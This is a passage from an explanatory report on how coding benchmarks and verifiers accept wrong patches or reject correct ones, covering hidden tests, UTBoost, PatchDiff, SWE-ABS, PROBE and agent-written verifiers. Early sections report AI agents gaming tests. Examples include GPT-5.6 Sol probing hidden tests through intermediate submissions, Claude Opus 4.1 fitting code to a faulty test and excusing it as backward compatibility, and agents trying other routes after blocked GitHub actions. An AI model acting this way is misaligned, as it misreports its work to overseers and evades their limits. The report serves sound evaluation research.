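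Holding tests back makes it harder for an agent to fit its code to them. If the agent has seen only the $840 test, a hidden test of a $1,000 order, which should have $40 freight, will expose a function that handles $840 as a special case. *TDFlow* (2025) notes that the agent sees none of the developers' tests in the standard SWE-bench setup. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Showing some tests and holding back others is a reasonable compromise.

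Hidden tests seem to be less useful for detecting cheating afterwards. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared them with LLM judges and a check for edited test files. The judges were very effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

Hidden tests also lose their value if the agent can keep submitting patches and learning from the results. According to Rogero, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Even with visible tests, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate in ImpossibleBench from 33% to 38%, although it also raised the success rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. The safest arrangement is to run the hidden tests once, after the agent has finished, and not to send it the results.

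The scoring environment should be separate from the one where the agent works. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends clearing all data left over from earlier tasks and keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach. It reports that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, without completing any of them. For benchmarks built from public code, separation also means limiting internet access, since the developers' fix is often online. Such limits can be difficult to enforce. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub.

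Separation doesn't stop a patch from interfering with the tests while they run, so someone also has to read the changes. A program can flag every edit to a test file or to the settings that control testing, but finding code written to fit the tests takes more judgement. In ImpossibleBench, LLM judges detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One task was to stop using two outdated option names in Django, but the altered test required an old name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and justified it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted this explanation.

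METR searched for suspicious runs by checking for unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. On a shared set of runs, both methods found the same two cases of cheating, but two more were found only by the model and one only by the score check. METR therefore suspects that its totals are too low. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people had to review the flagged runs.

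Telling an agent not to cheat has mixed results. On one METR task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. But on ImpossibleBench's contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and point out any faulty test. The ImpossibleBench instructions may have worked better because they gave the model something else to do. When ImpossibleBench also let agents end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

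## Wrong code that passes its tests and correct code that fails them

The agent's patch to the freight function subtracted $500 from the order value and charged 8% of the result, so the freight on an empty order was minus $40. Suppose the agent repairs this by adding a line that returns zero when the order is empty. The tests for $840 and $0 now both pass, but an order of $300 still gets a freight charge of minus $16.

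Each test checks the result for one input. There are about a million possible order values up to $10,000, counted in cents, and many wrong functions give the right freight at $0 and $840. Tests are still useful because most programs follow a small number of rules. The supplier's terms have one rule up to $500 and another above it, so a tester can pick a value or two from each range. But the agent's code may divide the inputs differently. Its line for empty orders created a special case that isn't in the terms, so the test at $0 doesn't check how the code handles other small orders.

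### Code that no test runs and results that no test checks

A wrong patch can pass because the tests never reach the faulty code. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) gives an example from the Cardano blockchain's ledger software. The task was to remove a declaration from many data types throughout the program. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 removed all the declarations that the tests checked but left five in another part of the code, so its patch passed. When the researchers extended the tests to the whole program, 5 of 74 checks failed, one for each declaration the model had missed.

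Tracing can reveal such gaps, but it doesn't help when a test runs the faulty line and checks too little. A test that calls the freight function with $840 and checks only that the result is positive would pass with the original, wrong charge of $67.20.

*From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic et al., 2025) describes a real case from a Java library that reads command-line options. One function converts text to a number. The developers' fix returns a decimal type for "4.5" and a whole-number type for "4", while the generated patch returns the decimal type for both. The patch passes because the relevant tests check only "4.5", but code that expects a whole number could crash. A coverage report would show no gap, because the tests run the line that converts the text.

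*SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a method for strengthening the tests in SWE-bench, calls these two weaknesses "coverage gaps" and "semantic blind spots".

### The missing test for PolyFit

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examine a SWE-bench task from seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The task is to make seaborn's PolyFit function, which draws a curve through a set of points, handle missing values. Since a point needs both coordinates, the function should ignore any row that lacks x or y.

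IBM's agent SWE-1.0 wrote a patch that removes the missing values from x and from y separately. If the two lists then have different lengths, the function stops with an error. Take four points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 2, 4, 6, 8, and delete some of the values:

| Missing values | x after removal | y after removal | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y in row 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | fits the right curve |
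| x in row 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | stops with an error |
| x in row 3, y in row 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 4, 6, 8 | fits a wrong curve |

The original test covers only data in which both x and y are missing, as in the top row, so the patch passed. In simplified form, this is the test that was missing:

```
data     = table(x=[1, 2, None, 4], y=[2, 4, 6, 8])
complete = table(x=[1, 2, 4],       y=[2, 4, 8])
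assert fit(data) == fit(complete)
```

Yu and colleagues added a test of this kind, with missing values only in x, and the patch failed it with the error message.

The bottom row of the table is worse for a user because the fitted line is wrong, there is no error message, and the chart would look plausible. Only rows 2 and 4 of the data are complete, and both lie on the line y = 2x. But the two shortened lists have the same length, so the patch pairs their values by position and gets the points (1, 4), (2, 6) and (4, 8). The best straight line through those is about y = 1.29x + 3.

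The developers' own fix handles rows with one missing value, which may be why they thought a single test was enough. Tests written alongside a reference solution tend to check where that solution could go wrong, but an agent that solves the problem differently can make mistakes those tests don't check for.

### How UTBoost searches for wrong patches

UTBoost looks for gaps like this one across SWE-bench. It gives the language model GPT-4o the issue, the developers' tests and a list of the project's files, and GPT-4o picks three files where new tests might belong. The model narrows the choice to particular functions and then to particular lines. It then writes the tests, making 61 attempts per task at different levels of randomness.

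UTBoost runs the new tests on two versions of the program, one with the developers' fix and one with the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the tests and both patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate. Generating the tests cost an average of $1.60 per task, and running everything took 300 hours on cloud servers.

The researchers found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Some of these belong to both of the subsets they studied, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

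| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the subset | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 | 26 |
| Agents' patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed by correcting the log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, without duplicates | 176 | 169 |

SWE-bench's log reader determines which tests passed by searching the printed output for text patterns. For some Django tests, the output has the test's name on one line and a description with the result on the next, and the log reader recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Mistakes like this affected the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks in each subset, so a test can run and fail without affecting the verdict.

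The new tests showed that 28% of the passing patches on the 23 Lite tasks and 16% on the 26 Verified tasks were wrong. These rates apply only to tasks whose tests Yu and colleagues had already found inadequate, so the effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. Amazon's Q Developer agent led the Verified ranking with 275 of 500 tasks solved, but seven of those patches (2.5%) were wrong, and its score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The second-place agent, devlo, lost only three patches, which left the two tied. Errors of this size hardly change an estimate of an agent's ability, but they can change the order of agents with close scores.

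The counts are minimums because UTBoost can examine a task only if at least one agent has passed it, and it finds a wrong patch only if a generated test triggers the mistake. The 93 developers OpenAI hired to review the tasks for SWE-bench Verified missed the gaps in these 26 tasks. But their review concentrated on vague descriptions and on tests that reject correct solutions, so it wasn't well suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones.

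### Comparing a patch with the reference solution

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behavior between two patches. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix and instructs the model to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tests target functions that the patches change or that call the changed code. To exclude flaky tests, PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs on one version and fails at least once on the other.

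PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 passing patches that the researchers had also run through the developers' full test suites. One of these patches addresses a bug in SymPy, the algebra library, where creating an ordinary point such as (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so it allows (1, 2) but also allows a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary number *i*. PatchDiff's test creates such a point and checks that this raises an error.

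A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The issue descriptions are often too vague to settle such cases, and more testing can't show which behaviour is right if nobody has specified it.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that had worked before and 6 fixed only part of the problem. The rest made harmful extra changes or contained plain coding errors. From this sample and the failures in the full test suites, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' success rates by about 6 percentage points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, so it may be too low. It is higher than UTBoost's 2.5% for Amazon's agent partly because UTBoost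 counts only patches with a demonstrated error, while Wang and colleagues extrapolate from a sample.

The reference solution can also be wrong. Another SymPy task involves converting tuples, a Python sequence type, into code. A tuple with one element needs a comma before the closing bracket, as in `(1,)`. The developers' fix always adds this comma, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is invalid Python. The agent's patch leaves the comma out when the tuple is empty. The comparison flags this difference even though the agent's patch handles the case better. Users of such a tool therefore need to read the differing results before rejecting a patch.

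### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also require more than the task does. In the `get_annotation` case, correct patches failed because they used a different function name. Such tests were one reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Of the 138 tasks in its audit, 49 had tests that enforced details of the developers' solution, 26 had tests for features the description didn't mention, and 7 had other faults.

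One of the 26 concerns a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. The developers' change addressed three reported issues, and their tests cover all three. But the task description includes only one, that the function misses the root zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit were flawless, an agent working from the description alone could hardly score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

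A model can pass an overly strict test if it has memorized the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a parameter with this name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Comparisons between models can therefore be unfair, because the same test may reject a correct patch from one model and accept a patch from another that has memorized the solution. This contamination was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark.

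The *Longtail-SWE* benchmark uses AI agents to check and correct its tests. Dobrovolskii and colleagues collected tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Erlang, Haskell and Kotlin. For each task, one agent attempts a solution, another judges whether the task and its tests are fair, and a third repairs any faults. The cycle repeats until three judges accept the task.

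In one Erlang task, a program accepted a module's description as a list of characters, and the agent had to make it also accept the more compact binary form. Opus 5.5 did this correctly in all three attempts, but all three patches failed because the tests also required the program to convert the old lists to binary form, which was not in the task instructions. The same patches pass the corrected tests, which still check that the program stores a binary description exactly but check only that it processes a list successfully.

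The researchers repeated this comparison on 63 tasks whose descriptions had stayed the same during the repairs. They ran 189 patches from Opus 5.5, three per task, against both versions of the tests.

| | Old tests | Corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass | 29.1% | 67.2% |
| Tasks with at least one passing patch | 36.5% | 77.8% |
| Tasks with three passing patches | 20.6% | 54.0% |

The old tests passed 55 patches and the corrected tests passed 127, so at least 72 of the 134 original failures became passes. If the corrected tests are right, more than half of the original failures were correct patches that the old tests wrongly rejected. The pass rate of a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, also rose, from 15.2% to 31.0%.

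Loosening a test too far would also raise the pass rate. The researchers required every corrected test suite to fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, which rules out tests that accept everything. Some repairs also made the tests stricter, as in the Cardano case. But nobody has yet independently measured the finished benchmark's error rate. The 63 tasks are also not typical, because the researchers deliberately kept candidates whose tests looked too specific but repairable.

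Sometimes it is better to change the task description than the tests. One task asked agents to combine two statistical summaries in a Julia package, and its tests included rules for cases the 68-word description left open. For example, if both summaries contain a value for the same entry, the result has to keep the later one, though keeping the earlier one would also be reasonable. The repaired description is 401 words long and states the rules, and the tests are unchanged.

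A test suite can be too strict and too lenient at once. Dobrovolskii and colleagues had a language model judge 364 tasks from an earlier construction method that lacked their repair stage. The model flagged 90% of the tasks, which is probably too many. It reported hidden requirements for particular names or exact outputs in 300 tasks and insufficient coverage in 323, so it must have reported both faults in at least 295. The researchers also compared their panel of three judges with human decisions on 65 other tasks. The panel caught 49 of the 51 faulty tasks but rejected 7 of the 14 acceptable ones. The two engineers who made the human decisions initially disagreed about 25 of the 65, so people find these faults hard to recognise too.

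### The position at the end of 2026

OpenAI originally chose SWE-Bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew its support because of an audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the flagged tasks (27% of all public tasks) to be broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34%) to be broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed.

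A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks can't be solved because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tests that let incomplete solutions pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

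OpenAI traces the problem to the source of the tasks. Developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to check that particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, rather than as a neutral standard for every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

The same distinction is useful outside benchmarks. Tests that passed before the change use only names from the old code, so they are less likely to reject a patch over a name the task never stated. Tests written with a reference solution deserve more suspicion when a patch fails them.

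### Security

Functional tests mostly use inputs typical of ordinary users, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a system command from text supplied by a user. An attacker can add their own command to that text, and the program will run it. An agent that had to fix this limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests contained only harmless text.

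Bai and colleagues analysed 1,030 runs by seven agent systems on security-related tasks. In 170 runs (16.5%), the code passed the functional checks but a manual review confirmed a vulnerability. The share among passing runs is at least as high, because the 1,030 include runs that failed the checks. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48% of the 170 runs, introduced a new weakness in 31%, and provided inadequate protection in 21%. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may do better. But people reviewed only code that a security scanner or a risk score had flagged, so the count excludes vulnerabilities that both missed.

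Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested function and security separately. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 requests for new features in open-source projects, with an average of 67 functional and 3.5 security tests each. The requests describe what the feature should do but don't mention security. The best combination they tried, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent system, passed the functional tests on 57% of the tasks, but its solutions were both functional and secure on only 11.8%. About four in five of the working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

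This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary programming, because the researchers chose features that human developers had first implemented insecurely. They kept a task only if that insecure version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so the functional tests were certain to miss at least one vulnerability. The experiment does show how often an agent repeats such a mistake when nobody warns it. Telling the agent which type of vulnerability to avoid improved security but reduced the share of working solutions by 7 percentage points.

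Security tests can also check too little. SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, checks each repair with an input that triggers the original fault. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of these tasks. But a patch can pass by suppressing the crash from that one input without fixing the underlying weakness, and the agent may also have memorised the published fix.

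### Speed, readability and what maintainers accept

A test that checks only a function's result will pass no matter how long the function takes. One issue in SWE-bench Verified is a request to stop Django from querying its database when a login request has no username. The login fails with or without the query, so a test has to count the queries to detect the difference. Readability is harder to test because it depends on whether the next developer can understand and change the code.

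A project's maintainers judge all of this when they decide whether to accept a change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these patches years earlier, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them.

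METR uses this 68% to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for wordy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. METR therefore also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, and set the threshold at 80% of the way. About 85% of the human patches met it. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their automated test scores, so minor objections alone don't explain the gap.

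The comparison could make the models look worse than they are. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline. The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR also expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The review was lenient in other respects, because METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers not to require new tests.

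The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited were faulty, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. METR looked at individual failed patches, many of which would have been wrong under any tests, and maintainers could also reject a working patch for its style.

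## Measuring and strengthening a verifier before relying on it

An auditor can estimate how often a verifier accepts wrong outputs or rejects correct ones by running it on outputs known to be wrong and outputs known to be correct. The auditor needs both kinds, because a verifier that rejects every output also catches every wrong one. The correct outputs should solve the task in several ways, or the test won't expose a verifier that accepts only the reference solution.

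The agent's real mistakes are the best wrong outputs for testing a verifier, but someone has to find them first. Planting an error in a correct output is quicker.

### Planting errors in a calculation

Freight on the earlier $840 crate order is 8% of the part above $500, so the correct charge is $27.20 and the total is $867.20, or $18.07 a crate. The table shows four errors an auditor could plant. We assume in the last column that someone other than the agent has worked out the formula from the supplier's terms.

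| Planted error | Altered solution | Recomputed from the agent's numbers | Recomputed from the supplier's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | freight is $22.70, later values unchanged | caught | caught |
| Sign | 840 − 27.20 = 812.80, so $16.93 a crate | missed | caught |
| Unit | the total is 867.20 euros | caught only if the program reads units | caught only if the program reads units |
| Premise | the threshold is $600, so $17.90 a crate | missed | caught |

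Recomputing from the agent's numbers misses the sign error because the later values follow from it. The program would have caught the error if the auditor had changed only the result, writing 840 + 27.20 = 812.80. Agents often build on their mistakes, so the auditor should carry most planted errors through to the final answer. Otherwise the test will overstate how well the verifier works.

The correct solutions need variety too. An agent could calculate the freight as 8% of $840 minus 8% of $500 (67.20 − 40 = 27.20), or report the price per crate as $18.0667. A verifier that rejects either is too strict.

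### What a perfect score on 40 errors shows

Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors and the verifier catches them all. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share *m* of such errors, its chance of catching 40 in a row is (1 − *m*)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

A verifier that misses more than about 7% of errors like the 40 planted ones would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 40. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives nearly the same upper bound on the miss rate, 7.5%. If the verifier misses one of the 40, the bound rises to about 11%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss. The same arithmetic works for false rejects, with 40 correct outputs in place of the 40 errors.

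The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. If all 40 are swapped digits, the result is no evidence that the verifier catches wrong premises. With ten errors of each kind in the table, a perfect score bounds the miss rate at 7% for that mixture, but at 26% for each kind separately. The calculation also assumes the errors are independent. Forty versions of one error with different numbers are closer to one trial than to forty, because a verifier that catches one will probably catch them all.

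### Planting faults in code

Programmers have planted faults in code to test their tests since the 1970s, a method known as mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a correct program and runs the tests on the result, which is called a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived. Here is a correct version of the freight function:

```
def freight(order):
    if order <= 500:
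        return 0
    return 0.08 * (order - 500)
```

Suppose the only tests are that an $840 order costs $27.20 to ship and an empty order costs nothing.

| Change | Freight at $840 | Freight at $0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0.08` becomes `0.8` | $272 | $0 | caught |
| `order - 500` becomes `order` | $67.20 | $0 | caught |
| `order <= 500` becomes `order <= 0` | $27.20 | $0 | survives |
| `order <= 500` becomes `order < 500` | $27.20 | $0 | survives |

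The mutant with `order <= 0` behaves like the agent's faulty patch, which charges minus $16 on a $300 order. It shows that the suite needs a test between $0 and $500. The mutant with `order < 500` is harmless because it handles only an order of exactly $500 differently from the original code, and both return zero for it. No test can catch such an equivalent mutant, so counting it as a miss would overstate the miss rate.

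Changes to a single symbol are simpler than most mistakes agents make. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared them with faults written by a language model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They applied 32 standard kinds of small change to the developers' fixes and had GPT-5-mini write ten plausible but wrong variants of each fix. Small changes passed the official tests in 50 tasks and the model's variants passed in 380, so a test suite that catches every small change can evidently still pass a plausible wrong patch. Some of the changes and variants that passed may be equivalent to the original fix, although the researchers filtered out the ones they could identify.

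### Writing tests against wrong patches that survive

*SWE-ABS*, from March 2026, describes a method with two stages. In the first, GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' fix and the developers' tests, and writes additional tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. It then loosens new tests that depend on details of the developers' fix. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, one generated test required an error message to match word for word. The looser version checks only that the message contains a few key words and the relevant column names.

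A program then traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed code or depend on it. It records which of these lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes tests for the rest.

In the second stage, the model writes up to two wrong patches per task that are meant to pass the original tests. In another astropy task, data files use the word NO, in any mix of capital and small letters, to mark a value to be ignored. One wrong patch recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes because the tests contain only the first two spellings. A majority vote of three language-model judgments then determines whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the developers' fix. If a patch behaves differently but passes, GPT-5 writes a test that the patch fails. If a patch behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

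The vote is necessary because the model doesn't always add the bug it describes. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, it described adding a bug but only deleted a comment. In a sample of 100 patches, the vote matched human labels 98% of the time.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches, written by 30 agents, that had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread across 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The method cost $2.50 per task.

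Most of this effect came from simply writing more tests. The initial tests rejected patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for unreached lines raised that number to 198. Adding tests to catch the wrong patches that still passed raised it to 251, so checking what the lines do helped much more than reaching every line.

### Variants that locate the missing test

Li and colleagues' tool, PROBE, creates incorrect patches before it writes any tests. Each incorrect patch that passes the official tests indicates a missing check, and a language model writes a test to add that check.

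In the task django-11276, an incomplete patch passed the official tests because they checked only the output of the function `escape()`. Django's developers had changed how `escape()` encodes special characters. They had also updated `urlize()`, which has to reverse this encoding before it processes web addresses. The agent Trae changed only `escape()`.

PROBE made a variant of the developers' fix by altering the code in `urlize()`. The variant also passed the existing tests, which showed that none of them covered this part of the fix. GPT-5-mini then wrote a test that sends an address through both functions and checks the final result. The developers' fix passes this test, but the variant and Trae's patch fail it.

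Li and colleagues classified the test gaps in 77 tasks with surviving variants. In 43 of them the tests tried too few inputs, and in 15 they skipped a path that the fix had changed. In 13 the tests ran the right code but checked too little of the result. In the other 6 they left out conditions in the surrounding system, such as a setting that already had a value.

PROBE has several safeguards against rejecting valid alternatives to the developers' fix. The generated tests may call only the program's public functions. The developers' fix has to pass each test, and at least one surviving variant has to fail it. PROBE also rewrites the fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discards any test that a rewritten version fails. Finally, a language model screens out tests that still depend on details of the fix. The last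 two filters removed 302 of 1,316 tests.

The remaining tests, which cover 211 tasks, rejected 329 patches by ten leading agents, about 8.5% of the roughly 3,850 that had passed. Two repetitions of the whole procedure rejected 312 and 353 patches, so the total doesn't depend much on the run.

Several agents appear in both studies with the same original score. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of them solved under each set of tests.

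| Agent | Official tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 78.8 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

The average fall is 7.0 percentage points with PROBE and 14.4 with SWE-ABS. PROBE may miss wrong patches that SWE-ABS catches, or SWE-ABS may reject more correct ones. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of patches were wrong, which is between the 8.5% that PROBE rejected and the 19.8% that SWE-ABS rejected, but their estimate covered other agents.

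### When stronger tests start to reject correct work

Some of the tests SWE-ABS added were too strict. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests enforced details of the developers' fix. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data. The developers fixed the crash and, in the same line, limited the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue doesn't ask for any particular limit, but a generated test enforced the 42-character limit, so a patch that fixed the crash and kept the usual limit of 240 could fail.

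The researchers corrected these tests by hand before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without the 53 tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of the patches, so almost a quarter of the rejections depend on tests that a person had to repair. The paper's false-negative rate of 10.6% is the share of all tasks that these 53 make up. It doesn't measure how often the tests reject a correct patch.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task is to pass a database password in an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches without this conversion passed the earlier tests but failed a new one that uses a number as the password. A numeric password would cause an error in those patches, but the request as *SWE-ABS* summarises it doesn't mention one. A reviewer could reasonably call the patches incomplete or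 the test too strict.

Two of the PROBE researchers read 66 of the rejected patches and judged them all to be wrong, although the paper elsewhere mentions one ambiguous case. Using the same calculation as for the 40 planted errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of mistaken rejections is about 4% if the sample contained none and 7% if it contained one. This is better evidence than SWE-ABS provides, but the two researchers had also built the tool.

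Wrongful rejections add up, as random failures do. If ten new tests each independently reject 1% of correct patches, together they reject almost 10%. Each round of new tests also usually has fewer wrong patches left to find. An auditor can decide when to stop by reading what each round newly rejects. If 19 of the first 20 rejections are real errors, the round was worthwhile. If the next round rejects six patches and three are correct, it removes as much good work as bad. Keeping some correct solutions hidden from whoever writes the tests, and running each new version of the suite on them, also helps reveal wrongful rejections.

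### Verifiers that agents write themselves

Most tasks have no official tests to strengthen, so developers may want an agent to write the verifier. Three studies from late 2026 measured how well this works.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program for each of 222 tasks that passes or fails any attempted solution. The tasks involve calling tools, changing the state of a simulated system such as a bank's records, and repairing code. The agents saw only what someone solving the task would see. The researchers then ran the programs on hidden solutions, 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong. The correct solutions include alternative methods, and the wrong ones include deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

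*SWEPatchTest* covers 619 software issues in ten programming languages. For each issue, an agent writes a test suite, which is then used to judge an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches by other agents. The table shows some of the best results from both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifierBench | GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
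| VerifierBench | Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| SWEPatchTest | GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% |
| SWEPatchTest | Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| SWEPatchTest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% |

These verifiers' main weakness is rejecting correct work. All 19 models in VerifierBench's main comparison rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted correct ones. On average, they accepted 79% of correct solutions for tool calls, but only 40% for code and 28% for changes to a simulated system.

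In the records of nine models, verifiers that failed every solution to their task produced 88% to 96% of the false rejects, meaning correct solutions that received a "fail" verdict. Running such a verifier on one correct solution would reveal the problem.

The agents that Yin and colleagues studied often wrote verifiers that rejected correct solutions. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless query that the task allowed. It used up its budget for running code before its own test of a correct solution passed, but it submitted the verifier anyway, and the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. In a Django task, the verifier wrongly banned edits to some files. The agent had tested it with a correct patch, but that patch edited a file the verifier allowed, and more tests on that file wouldn't have revealed the error.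 Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each of a verifier's conditions back to the task's instructions and testing it with a solution that differs in some permitted way.

The ranking in SWEPatchTest uses a stricter measure than the table. A suite counts as fully valid only if it fails on the old code, passes with the developers' fix, and judges every other patch correctly. GPT-5.6-sol ranked first, with fully valid suites on 9.2% of tasks, although its suites met the first two conditions on 59.3%. Even if suites judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, they would judge all of about 133 patches correctly on only 26% of tasks. The researchers also removed issues that were easy to reproduce, so results on routine work should be better.

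The labels in SWEPatchTest come from the official tests, which can be debatable. One issue concerns the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the tests written by GPT-5.6-sol ignored it. GPT-5.6-sol's tests also required an error for an empty list, which the official tests don't. The issue doesn't specify the order or how to handle an empty list. Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements about unstated requirements.

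Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such verifiers by giving the agent better guidance. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to ordinary agent software. The first is a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, with a rule that records of what changed outrank the agent's own claims. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline service. The third is a set of nine principles for writing checks, such as testing the type of an error instead of its exact message.

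The study measures agreement with official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here *p* is the share of verdicts that agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the solutions are correct and the verifier passes half, a kappa of 0.787 means that 89% of verdicts agree, and 0.465 means 73%. A missing verdict counts as an error. All the systems in the table used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

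| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary agent systems |
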